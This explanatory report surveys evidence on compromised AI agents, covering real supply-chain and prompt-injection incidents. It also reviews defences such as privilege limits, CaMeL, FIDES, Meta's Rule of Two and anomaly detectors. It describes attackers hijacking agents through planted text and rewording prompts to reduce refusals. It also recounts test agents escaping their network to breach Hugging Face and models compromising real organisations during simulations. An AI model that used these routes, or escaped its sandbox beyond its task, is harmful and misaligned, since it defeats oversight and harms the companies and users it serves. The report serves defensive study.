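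Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe their ten-entry list as a shared language and a guide to action, but they also write that its entries "are not theoretical risks" and name an incident or demonstration for six of them. Two of these examples are weaker evidence than that wording suggests. Matsuoka found no established exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and a destructive instruction planted in Amazon's Q coding assistant failed to run because of an error. Matsuoka calls the Order 66 analysis neither a dismissal nor a prediction, and had found no public case of the complete attack as of 5 August 2026.

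A company can make some decisions without knowing how likely each attack is. If a list of approved accounts blocks every known route to a fraudulent payment, the company doesn't need to know which route an attacker would prefer. It would still need some idea of how often attackers try before deciding how much the list is worth and how many genuine payments it is willing to delay.

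## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have turned real agents against their users, mostly by altering software that people install alongside the agents. In early 2026, an outsider also seems to have hijacked a company's agent through text the agent read, although the public evidence for that step is incomplete. None of the best-documented cases closely resembles the furniture fraud, in which an agent acts on a poisoned memory and quietly pays a thief.

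### Four levels of evidence

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four levels. The first three examples in the table are Matsuoka's own.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A controlled experiment in which researchers build an attack and measure it | *Sleeper Agents* |
| B | A security problem in a real product, without established malicious use | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
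| C | A confirmed incident, such as a malicious component in circulation or a real system compromised | The altered Amazon Q extension |
| D | A claim about a capability or motive, with no reproducible observation behind it | The six agencies' procurement scenario |

The letters aren't a ranking. A level A experiment may have better measurements than any incident, but it can't show that anyone has attacked a real victim. For example, researchers tested AgentWorm on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant that people run on their own computers. One message led an agent to write the attack into its own start-up file and pass it on to other agents. The whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The result is level A because the test ran on an isolated network.

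Level B covers most of what security researchers report to vendors. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a response to posts on a security blog, AWS acknowledges that two coding tools could run certain commands without asking the user if the user had a chat session open and accessed a malicious file. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise those commands.

Level C is broad enough to include both a malicious instruction that never ran and an attack that exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 people. "Confirmed" therefore means that something hostile appeared outside the laboratory, regardless of how much harm it did.

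### An extension, an email tool and a marketplace

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for code editors. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with overly broad rights to insert malicious code into the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically shipped it in version 1.84.0. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems.

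Matsuoka points out that a mistake in the code, rather than any limit on what the agent could delete, prevented the damage. How the attacker got in is disputed. CyberInsider reports that he claimed to have received administrator rights after submitting a proposed change from a new account, but the security researcher Michael Bargury found no trace of that proposal in GitHub's event logs. Amazon publicly acknowledged the altered release only after the news site 404 Media reported on it.

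The postmark-mcp attack did reach its goal. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. Someone with no connection to the company published an MCP server under its name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, to let agents send email through Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor built users' trust over 15 versions, then hid a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent copies of their emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the backdoor to 17 September, so the impostor may have spent only two days building trust.

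The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the added line as telling agents to include a hidden recipient. ThaiCERT describes it as code that copied every email to the attacker's server, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also classes it as malicious code. If the latter two are right, a better-trained model would not have prevented the copying, because the MCP server added the recipient after the model had finished writing. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so that figure doesn't show how many people's mail the attacker received.

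OpenClaw's users find new skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security, which also flagged postmark-mcp, examined 2,857 of these skills and found 341 malicious ones. 335 of them used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers. This ordinary malware took victims' data without needing the agent to do anything more for the attacker. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

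In a more recent case, in May 2026, malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud got into about 323 npm packages. Matsuoka, drawing on another organisation's analysis, describes how it added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings on infected computers. The hook ran the malware again at the start of each session, stole credentials, and looked for other code folders where it could plant the same hook. Deleting the agent's conversation history or replacing its model would not have removed the hook.

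### How the Nx attack used developers' own agents

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. In August 2025, an automated check pasted the title of each proposal into a command, so an attacker could put commands in a title and the check would run them with the project's permissions. This was ordinary command injection and involved no language model.

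Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that Adnan Khan, a security researcher, publicly pointed out the flaw on 22 August. Nx removed the check from its main branch that day, according to the security company Socket, but older branches still contained it. An attacker exploited the flaw two days later.

According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, the attacker's commands then obtained a token with write access to the project. The attacker used it to create a branch with an altered script, start the publishing process on that branch, and delete the traces. The publishing process gave the script access to the npm token for releasing Nx packages, and the script sent that token to the attacker.

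On 26 August, he published malicious versions of several packages, which stayed available for four hours. When a developer installed one, a script collected passwords and keys from the computer. It also looked for three command-line AI agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q), started any it found with settings that skip the user's approval, and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. The script then published the results on GitHub under the developer's account.

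Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, but that the agents helped the attacker take data in under a quarter of cases. About half of all victims had at least one of the three agents installed, and many of those agents weren't properly configured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

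He rewrote the prompt at least twice during the attack. One version described the task as authorised security testing, which led to more refusals.

The agents added little to the damage. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets from the first phase as a whole. The script's own search found most of the secrets. The script ran with the developer's rights, so it could have read the same files without an agent. Wiz suggests that attackers use AI because it makes malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, though less reliable.

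The attacker did much more harm with the stolen GitHub tokens, using them to make over 6,700 private repositories public. The repositories came from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitHub had taken down the first leaks quickly, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later.

These agents fit the definition of a compromised agent, since they used legitimate access to serve an adversary. But the adversary had already got past the company's defences before they started, so they are a poor example of an agent giving an outsider a way in.

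### How someone published a false version of Cline

The attack on Cline is a better example. Cline makes an AI coding agent, and on 21 December 2025 it set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests people post on its GitHub page. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), explains that anyone on GitHub could submit a report and that the agent could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore hijack the agent by hiding an instruction in a report's title.

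The agent could read Cline's code and edit bug reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish a release. However, it shared a cache (temporary storage) with the automated process that published nightly versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine contents, then put altered files in their place. The nightly process would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's nightly publishing credentials. Khan notes in *Clinejection* that these credentials had the same power as those for full releases.

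Khan, who had also warned about Nx, reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not address it until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The new version, which was available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw without asking the user. Cline compared it with the previous release and found no other change except the version number. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline reports that nobody took any user data, but whoever used the token could have published malicious code instead.

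Nobody disputes that the release was unauthorised, but the evidence that somebody hijacked the agent to get the token is weaker. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't state how the actual attacker obtained the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that an attacker found Khan's test code before Khan published his findings and used the flaw to steal Cline's secrets. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is more cautious and uses the word "reportedly". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites Cline's advisory for the stolen token and Khan's research for the flaw.

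A hijack is the most likely explanation, since the flaw was exploitable for seven weeks and led to this token. But Matsuoka grades each step of an attack separately. By that standard, the release belongs at level C, while the hijack still needs better evidence.

### The confirmed cases compared

| Case | What the attacker altered | Whose access the attack used | Harm | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
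| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An official extension | The user's, if the code had run | None known, because of a syntax error | AWS |
| Nx, August 2025 | Software packages, which then started agents | The developer's | Secrets of over 1,700 users leaked, and over 6,700 private repositories exposed | Strumpflohner for Nx, and Wiz |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | An MCP server | The agent's permission to send email | An unknown number of emails copied | Postmark and OSV |
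| Cline, February 2026 | A release, probably after hijacking an agent | The release process's | An unwanted program installed | Rizwan for Cline, but only the release |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | Skills | The user's | Malware that steals data, with an unknown number of victims | Koi Security, as The Hacker News reports |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Packages and agents' start-up settings | The developer's | Credentials stolen | An outside analysis that Matsuoka cites |

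Ordinary malicious code played a large part in nearly all of these cases, which is consistent with the surveys of public skills. Researchers have tested prompt injection through outside content far more than any other route, but it appears only in the Cline case. Attackers may prefer code because it works more reliably. In the Nx attack, for example, the script worked much better than the agents it started.

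All six cases also involve software that developers download. This may be partly because attackers focus on such software, but it is also because outsiders can inspect it. Anyone can download a public package and compare two versions, but people outside a company can't examine its office assistant's memory.

### Incidents without a compromised agent

Some well-known incidents often appear in discussions of compromised agents but don't fit the definition.

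In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens directly, without going through the chat agent, so making the agent more resistant to injection would not have helped. A company worried about this attack needs to protect and replace its tokens.

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers ran Claude Code themselves and used it to attack other organisations. They had to mislead the model about the purpose of the work, but they controlled the agent from the start, so for the targets this was an outside attack that used AI.

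The attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber attacks, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Matsuoka recounts that the agents looked for a way out of the test network while trying to solve a set of challenges. They found a previously unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet, and used credentials others had left exposed. They then uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and gained control of part of its production system. No person directed the individual steps, of which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 over five days.

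This was a real intrusion by AI agents, and Matsuoka classifies it as level C, though no adversary had compromised the agents. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, but using methods it had not authorised. They were outside attackers to Hugging Face, while for OpenAI they were more like the agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime.

Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six runs, models that were supposed to be working in a simulation compromised the systems of three real organisations. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 real computers ran it. A count of "AI agent attacks" would probably include these incidents, but they are not evidence of how often outsiders hijack or poison agents.

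### What the record leaves out

Many victims don't know they have been attacked. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about it. Yet that attack was unusually visible, since it published the stolen data on GitHub under names that anyone could search for. Anthropic's review similarly found that two of the organisations it contacted hadn't detected the intrusion.

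An attack that produces normal-looking records is even less likely to be discovered. After the furniture fraud, the supplier would eventually complain, and the company might find that it had paid the wrong account. But it could easily record the loss as invoice fraud and never examine the agent's memory. An attacker may also remove evidence, as the Nx attacker did by deleting his branches.

Companies that do find a compromised agent have little reason to publicise it, as the CERT Division found with human insiders. Software suppliers have to warn their users about a bad release, which is another reason so many of the public cases involve packages. A bank whose internal assistant leaked a file has no comparable group of users to warn, though the law may require it to notify the people affected.

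No one knows what share of incidents becomes public. Six public cases could mean 60 incidents if one in ten becomes public, or 600 if one in 100 does. The number of agents in use and the number of attempted attacks are also unknown, so a company couldn't estimate its own risk even from a complete list of incidents.

Security companies' figures don't fill the gap, partly because they count different things. Koi's audit implies that 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17% for skills analysed in the first weeks after OpenClaw's release. Liu and colleagues, who ran suspicious skills before counting any as malicious, confirmed only 0.16%. A company that installed 50 skills at random would have a more than 99% chance of getting a malicious one at Koi's rate, but an 8% chance at Liu and colleagues' rate. The registries, dates and standards of proof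 all differ.

Surveys of managers have a worse version of this problem. A question about whether a company has had "an AI agent security incident" could cover a hijacked assistant, a stolen token, a flaw that testers found, or an agent that deleted the wrong folder. Many of these surveys are run by security companies, which benefit from high figures because they have products to sell. Without the survey's definition of an incident and the evidence behind each answer, such a figure can't show how many agents an adversary has compromised.

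### Has anyone seen the full chain?

Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case that matched the whole Order 66 scenario, in which a dormant rule in many agents leads them to cause destruction together.

Parts of the chain have appeared separately. The Amazon Q attacker got a destructive instruction into an official product, but the instruction didn't run and had no hidden trigger. Mini Shai-Hulud survived in agents' settings, but its purpose was theft and it spread as ordinary code. An earlier piece of malware, Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread rapidly from package to package, infecting 796 in November 2025. It also contained code to destroy the files in a user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, but it didn't use a language model. AgentWorm spread from agent to agent through their models, but only in a laboratory.

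Separate confirmed incidents do not confirm an attack that combines them, as Matsuoka warns. For example, an attack that spreads well may be too conspicuous to stay dormant, and a rule that survives on one company's agents may not work on another's.

The absence of a case is also only moderately reassuring. The review uses sources that are relevant to particular steps and is not meant to be a complete list of incidents. A dormant rule would also leave no incident to find until someone activated it.

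Even a completed attack might be hard to recognise, because a fault in the model, poisoned memory, altered settings and ordinary malware can all produce the same sequence of tool calls. Matsuoka therefore counts an example as confirmed only if there is evidence that distinguishes a fault in the model from the other three. A company that wiped and rebuilt its agents before copying their memory and settings would probably have destroyed that evidence.

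## How can an agent's access be limited so that a compromise does less harm?

Even the most resistant models fall for some attacks, and an attacker who fails with emails can try a skill or a poisoned memory. A company that expects some attack to succeed has to consider what the agent could do afterwards, which depends more on the harness than on the model. Matsuoka points out that a backdoored model without authority may be harmless, while a clean model that is only slightly susceptible can do a lot of damage if its harness grants it too many rights.

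### Rights, identities and credentials

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights its work requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and times it needs. Their example of too much access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The procurement agent needs invoices, purchase orders and a way to pay, but not payroll.

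The agent also shouldn't be able to both edit suppliers' bank details and pay suppliers. The agencies recommend separating such duties, but splitting them between two agents would achieve little if the one making payments didn't check the details the other had entered.

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and to be listed in a registry of authorised agents. Services should refuse any agent that isn't listed. If 50 procurement agents shared one account, the company couldn't shut out one without stopping the other 49, and the finance system's log wouldn't show which agent had made a payment.

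Many keys work until somebody cancels them, which is why almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later. The six agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. For the furniture invoice, an authorisation service could issue a token that allows one payment of up to $40,000 to that supplier and expires in ten minutes, so a thief who found it an hour later couldn't use it.

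The time limit protects much less against a compromised agent, which can do its harm within the ten minutes. The token's narrow scope does help, provided the service takes the supplier and amount from the purchase order. If the agent supplies them from a tampered invoice, the attacker has in effect chosen the supplier and amount that the token allows.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing what it is authorised to do there. The agencies would address this with a central component that checks identity and permission at every request, and would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. For payments, the check has to cover the payee, the amount and the day's total as well as the agent's right to pay.

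### The procurement agent, redesigned

Suppose the company pays its 200 approved vendors from an account that holds $3 million. It pays about 30 invoices a day, worth $60,000 in total. The table shows the most an outsider could steal by taking full control of the agent, if nobody adds money to the account.

| What the agent can do | Largest loss in one day | Largest loss if nobody notices for five days |
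|---|---|---|
| Pay anyone any amount | $3 million | $3 million |
| Pay anyone, up to $100,000 a day | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay approved vendors up to $100,000 a day, and change their bank details | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay approved vendors up to $100,000 a day, with a person approving changes of bank details | $0, or $100,000 if the attacker deceives that person | $0, or $500,000 if the attacker deceives that person |

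The cap reduces the largest one-day loss by 97%. The vendor list adds no protection while the agent can edit it. If a person has to approve changes to the list, the attacker must deceive that person as well as the agent.

A hijacked agent could still pay genuine vendors up to $100,000 a day that the company doesn't owe them. The company would know who had the money and could probably recover most of it. A dishonest vendor is harder to deal with, since he is already on the vendor list. The finance system could limit the loss by requiring each payment to match an open purchase order. A supplier with one $40,000 order could then collect no more than $40,000, though he might still be paid for goods he never delivers.

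The finance system must enforce these limits itself and apply the cap to all the agents together. If each of 50 agents had its own $100,000 daily allowance, they could pay out $5 million in a day, more than the company has in the account.

The cap can delay legitimate payments. If invoices worth $130,000 fall due on the last day of the month, someone has to approve the last $30,000 or let it wait.

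### Egress control in practice

Payment limits don't protect the contracts the agent can read. Blocking unknown destinations is fairly easy, but the company also needs rules for the destinations it permits. The mail server could deliver the agent's messages only to approved vendors and colleagues. A gateway in front of the invoice tool could forward only files that arrived in the invoice inbox, so the agent couldn't pass contracts to the tool.

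Web addresses need similar care because an agent can hide stolen text in them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that can open addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it constructed itself.

The agencies advise having a person approve risky outbound network connections, but a person can't approve every connection an agent makes. A company could instead have someone approve each new destination once and set the network to block any destination that hasn't been approved.

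### What should a person approve?

The agencies say that system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, based on each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agent shouldn't decide, since a hijacked agent could treat a theft as routine.

Approval works badly when people have to give it constantly. If someone approved all 30 of the company's payments each day, she would make about 630 decisions in a month of 21 working days. At two minutes each, that would take 21 hours, nearly all of it spent on genuine invoices. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent prompts lead to "confirmation fatigue" and leave room for social engineering. Meta also says its own recommended designs can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

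Changes of bank details are much rarer. If four vendors change banks each month and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take an hour a month, and the approver has time to phone each vendor on a number the company already had. She should see the old and new account numbers directly from the finance system. If she saw only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent change as a correction to a postcode.

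### CaMeL: planning before reading

The controls so far limit what a hijacked agent can do. Other designs try to stop untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose the finance manager asks a CaMeL version of the procurement agent to pay the furniture supplier's latest invoice.

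1. A privileged model reads her request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it as a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter gives the invoice to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the amount and account number in a fixed format.
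4. The interpreter tags both values with their source and with who may read them. Anything computed from them inherits the tags.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

If the invoice contains an instruction to email the contracts to an outsider, no email is sent, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But if the invoice contains a false account number, the program would run exactly as planned and pay the wrong account, and only the policy can stop that payment.

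Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a suitable rule:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The agent must therefore never send money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data.

This rule would stop both the fraud and the genuine payment, since the genuine amount comes from the same untrusted invoice. The company needs a more specific rule, perhaps one that takes the account from the vendor list and accepts the invoice's amount if it matches the purchase order. Someone at the company has to write that rule before CaMeL can enforce it.

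*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by checking the whole program against such rules before any of it runs. If a required approval is missing, the checker finds a path through the program that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can use that path to repair it. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger loss of task performance. It adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to between two and four specialists, and ran 949 attack cases on each model.

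| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants'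 details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This blocked every attack in the test.

The results for older models are the most informative, because GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks and doesn't mean the model could resist stronger ones. They also ran CaMeL without policies, so the test measures how well CaMeL protects an agent's sequence of actions, but not whether it would stop the agent from using a false account number. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this evaluation, so an independent test would be useful.

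To measure how the defenses affect normal work, they used 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for those two. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve, but 13 points is still a lot for an agent that people use all day.

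Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can try another tool, whereas a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued anyway.

Untrusted data can also affect which of its existing paths a program takes. If the program pays urgent invoices today and holds the rest for review, an attacker can avoid review just by marking an invoice urgent.

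### Information-flow labels

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the agent plan as it goes. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

Labels combine when the agent combines data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

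Software outside the model then enforces two main policies. The agent can take a consequential action only if the decision to take it depends on trusted data alone, and it can send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

When an agent reads a stranger's email, the whole conversation would normally become untrusted, and the agent could no longer take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted content in variables. The agent receives only a variable's name, but it can pass the contents to a tool or have a quarantined model summarise them.

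Sometimes the agent needs information from the content to choose its next step. FIDES can then have the quarantined model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may let the agent act on this answer because a yes or no carries only one bit of information, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction. But an attacker who controls the answer could still do harm, for example by triggering a $40,000 payment when the question is whether an invoice is due.

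Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. This suggests that the policies stopped the attacks, and that hiding untrusted data mainly let the agent complete more tasks under them. This table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
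|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% when the researchers added policies to the ordinary agent, and FIDES raised it to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the variables and raised FIDES's result for travel from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so completion might fall less with a current one.

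The perfect security score depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it could easily trust a field that an attacker later finds a way to change.

Many of the banking failures were by design. Some tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment, and FIDES blocked the payment because the file was untrusted. A label can't show whether the user would have agreed to the file's instructions. The company can have a person approve those actions. It can instead mark certain files as trusted, but then anyone who can edit those files can direct the agent.

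### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is simpler and doesn't require a special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also includes making changes, so it covers fraudulent payments and deleted files.

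The procurement agent has all three properties, since it reads invoices, can access the finance system and makes payments. Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could research suppliers on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any contracts.

Counting properties by session creates a problem for agents with long-term memory. The furniture fraud began with an email in one session and ended with a payment six weeks later. If the company replaced invoices with a trusted electronic feed, the later session might seem to contain no untrustworthy input, even though the false account number was still in memory. The company would have to treat memory as untrustworthy input unless it recorded where each entry came from.

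Meta published no benchmark results with the rule, and its effect would depend heavily on how a company applied it. The rule is most useful early in a design, when removing one property may still take little work.

### A backdoored model in a sound harness

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planning model has not been compromised. If that model has a backdoor, it can write a harmful program in response to an innocent request. *CaMeLoT* treats values written directly into the program as trusted, so if the model inserted an attacker's account number there, it would pass the rule against tainted payments.

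These designs do make some triggers harder to use. In the earlier example of a backdoor that activates when an invoice mentions pallets and Rotterdam, the trigger would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools and could at most return false values. A trigger in the user's request or the list of available tools would still reach the privileged model.

The same assumption applies to tool descriptions, which the privileged model reads as trusted text. A poisoned description could shape the program from the start, so the company still has to review its components and pin their versions.

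The vendor list and the daily cap would still work, because they don't depend on why the agent requested a payment.

These limits can't prevent harm that an agent can do while obeying them. A hijacked agent could pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, or pay every invoice a week late. The quarantined model can also be deceived, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. An email might instruct it to return an empty summary, and the user would miss a contract deadline even though the agent had broken no rule.

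### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the procurement agent, which could still lose $100,000 a day after the redesign if someone deceived the approver.

Defences that try to make the model behave better appear to preserve more of an agent's usefulness. With Ruan and colleagues' self-revising defence, 1.0% of indirect injections and 6.7% of poisoned-memory attacks succeeded, compared with 13% to 66% for handcrafted defences across the four types of attack tested. The agents scored 91.9% to 95.0% on ordinary tasks. But the attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and even a 1% success rate would be too high for an agent that could empty a $3 million account.

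The agencies' advice is a good starting point but too blunt as a permanent rule, because the risk depends on an agent's authority as well as its task. The agencies also suggest deploying agents in phases and expanding their access and autonomy as evidence accumulates. The company could begin with an agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares payments. An ordinary program would then pay the approved accounts. The agent would still do the work that a conventional script does badly, and the company would lose very little by not letting it send the money.

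The agencies also recommend considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. If the furniture supplier can send its invoices in a fixed electronic format, a script can check and pay them without a language model reading the text.

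## How can a compromised agent be detected and restored?

A spending cap limits what a compromised agent can steal, but it doesn't help the company detect the compromise. In the furniture fraud, every action was permitted and the log was accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that records like these delay detection. The agent's user may not notice either, since many attacks keep any mention of the harm out of the agent's reply.

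A detector has to compare each action with something else, such as the assigned task, the agent's usual behaviour or the text that led to it. According to *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), an action can look correct and compliant until someone traces its history and finds an unnecessary tool call or a doubtful source for one of its values.

### Behaviour that doesn't fit

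An agent asked to summarise a contract has no obvious reason to send an email. A second model can check for such mismatches by comparing each action with the user's request, but requests rarely spell out every step. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports that one such system, TaskShield, let through about 2% of attacks but blocked roughly 30% of legitimate requests. It gives a false-alarm rate of 9.28% for MELON, which runs the agent twice. Rassul and Rashid took these figures from earlier work and didn't rerun either system.

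Another approach is to learn the usual order of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that flags a sequence if it breaks that order or its steps don't make sense together. It might catch a procurement agent that paid before looking up the purchase order. The furniture fraud followed the normal order, so only the account number could have revealed it.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much detection improves when a detector can read the text passing through an agent's tools. A detector that saw only which tools the agent called had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Access to the text raised this to 0.917, and a standard method based on decision trees reached 0.975. But when an attack changed only the inputs to a tool, such as an account number, one of the text-reading detectors caught 37% of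 57 cases.

Even the better results may overstate how well the detectors work. The attacked sessions all came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak avoided another common mistake by testing on tasks absent from the training data. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the weak detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

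Ordinary business often involves sending data to new destinations, so a new destination is a less reliable warning than it seems. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tried a check on recipients, and it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Combining it with a check on the order of tool calls still flagged 45%. A list of approved recipients causes fewer false alarms if someone keeps it complete.

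### Decoys

A honeytoken is a fake asset, such as a password or a customer record, that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is a strong sign of an attack. As *PHANTOM* (2026) points out, a fake credential can raise an alarm even if a thief tries it elsewhere. A skilled attacker may recognise a generic decoy, so a honeytoken should resemble the company's own records.

Decoys for agents need careful placement. If a fake contract is stored among real ones, an agent asked to list all contracts that expire in June will open it as part of its assigned task.

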